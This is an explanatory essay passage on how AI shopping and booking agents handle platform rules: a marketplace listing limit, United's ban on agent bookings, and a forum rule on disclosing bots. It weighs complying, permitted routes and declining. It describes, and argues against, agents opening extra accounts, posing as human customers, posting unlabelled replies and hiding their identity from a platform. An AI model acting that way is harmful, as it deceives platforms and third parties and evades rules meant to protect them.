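When a user wants something the platform forbids, an agent can often do the job within the rule or reach the same goal by a route the platform permits. If neither works, it can explain the rule to the user and leave the forbidden step to them. It should decline when no version of the act would be acceptable. The table applies these responses to the shop's marketplace's limit of ten new listings an hour, United's ban, and a hobby forum's rule against undisclosed bots.

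| | Ten listings an hour | United's ban | No undisclosed bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Publish the fifty listings in five batches | Don't book or change tickets | Label every reply |
| Use a permitted route | Ask for a higher limit or use an official bulk upload | Compare fares on services that allow agents | Ask the moderators to approve a bot account |
| Tell the user and let them act | Let the owner choose which listings go first | Let the owner buy the ticket | Let the owner write and post the reply |
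| Decline | Spreading the listings over several accounts | Posing as a human customer | Posting unlabelled replies as the owner |

The owner loses almost nothing if the agent follows the rate limit and publishes ten listings at the start of each hour, because the last batch goes up only four hours after the first. If the owner insists on having all fifty online within the hour because a sale is starting, the agent can publish the ten most important first and ask the marketplace for an exception. It shouldn't open four more accounts, even if the owner is willing to risk losing them. The limit also protects other sellers and the people who check new listings, and the owner can't accept harm on their behalf.

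With United, the agent can still find suitable flights on a service that permits agents, check them against the fair's opening hours, and tell the owner which one to buy. The owner then needs only a few minutes to book it in United's app. The agent should explain in a sentence why it won't book the flight itself, because an owner who hears only "I can't book this" may turn to a less careful agent and lose the ticket. It could also mention an equally good flight on an airline that accepts bookings by agents.

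It's less clear whether the agent may fill in the passenger details and leave the last click to the owner. United's definition includes software that acts partly on its own under supervision, and filling in the form is arguably part of making a ticket. It's safer for the agent to put the details in a note for the owner to copy.

In the forum, leaving the last step to the user can defeat the purpose of the rule. If the agent writes thirty replies and the owner pastes them in unread, the members are still talking to an undisclosed bot. It's different if the owner uses the agent's research to write an answer, checks it and stands behind it. Some forums also want members to disclose this kind of AI help, and the agent should tell the owner if this one does.

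The agent should decline to post without the AI label, even if the owner wants the sales and objects that members ignore labeled replies. Members probably do ignore them, which is a good reason for the rule. They want the label so that they can decide whether to read on, and an agent that left it off would be taking that decision away from them.

### Where reasonable positions part

Few people would defend extra accounts or secret bots in a forum once they consider who is harmed. People disagree about rules like United's, when the user understands the risk and still tells the agent to make the booking.

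One view holds that the agent should then go ahead, because the ticket and the money are the user's. A web browser doesn't check an airline's contract before it submits a form, and few people would want one that did. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning fits this view, because it treats the Assistant as a tool and the user as the one who acts. If that is right, the user should answer for breaking a contract, and refusing only makes the tool less useful.

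The opposing view compares the agent to an employee, who can refuse an instruction. O'Keefe and colleagues lean this way when they propose that agents have legal duties of their own. On this view, United may decide whom it does business with and how, without having to prove that each supervised booking would harm someone. Similarly, a hotel can refuse bookings through a particular travel agent without showing that the agent is dishonest.

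The comparison with a browser becomes weaker as agents do more. A browser sends what its user typed, whereas an agent chooses the flight, interprets the rules and may make thousands of similar bookings for other people on the same day. Its developer is therefore in effect setting a policy for all of them. If the developer decides that a user's consent overrides United's ban, the airline will face many agents that ignore the ban, and will probably respond by detecting and blocking agents more aggressively. One passenger's consent isn't enough to decide whether the policy is worth that response.

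For an ordinary traveller, the agent should therefore decline to make the purchase and give the traveller everything needed to complete it. This takes the traveller a few minutes, and it avoids risking the ticket and breaking a rule that the agent could easily respect. The case for declining is weaker if the traveller can't complete the purchase alone. For the man with the tremor, the agent should first look for another permitted route, such as the airline's telephone line or a friend who can help. If none is practical, a reasonable developer could let the agent proceed with the man's approval at each step, provided that it identifies itself, warns him that United may cancel, and stops if United refuses. Other developers would still have the agent decline, because the contract contains no exception, and would press United to add one.

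People also disagree about what should happen when a ban protects a dominant company from competition. If every agent complies, Amazon's own agent might win customers even if it is poor. Perplexity's supporters can fairly argue that if it had waited for permission, Amazon's shoppers would never have had a choice. But Perplexity withheld the one line of text that would have identified its agent to Amazon, and a company can contest a rule without hiding from the platform that enforces it. The European publishers who objected to Google's spam policy complained to a regulator, and Google rewrote the rule for everyone. That took well over a year, and a start-up may not be able to wait that long.
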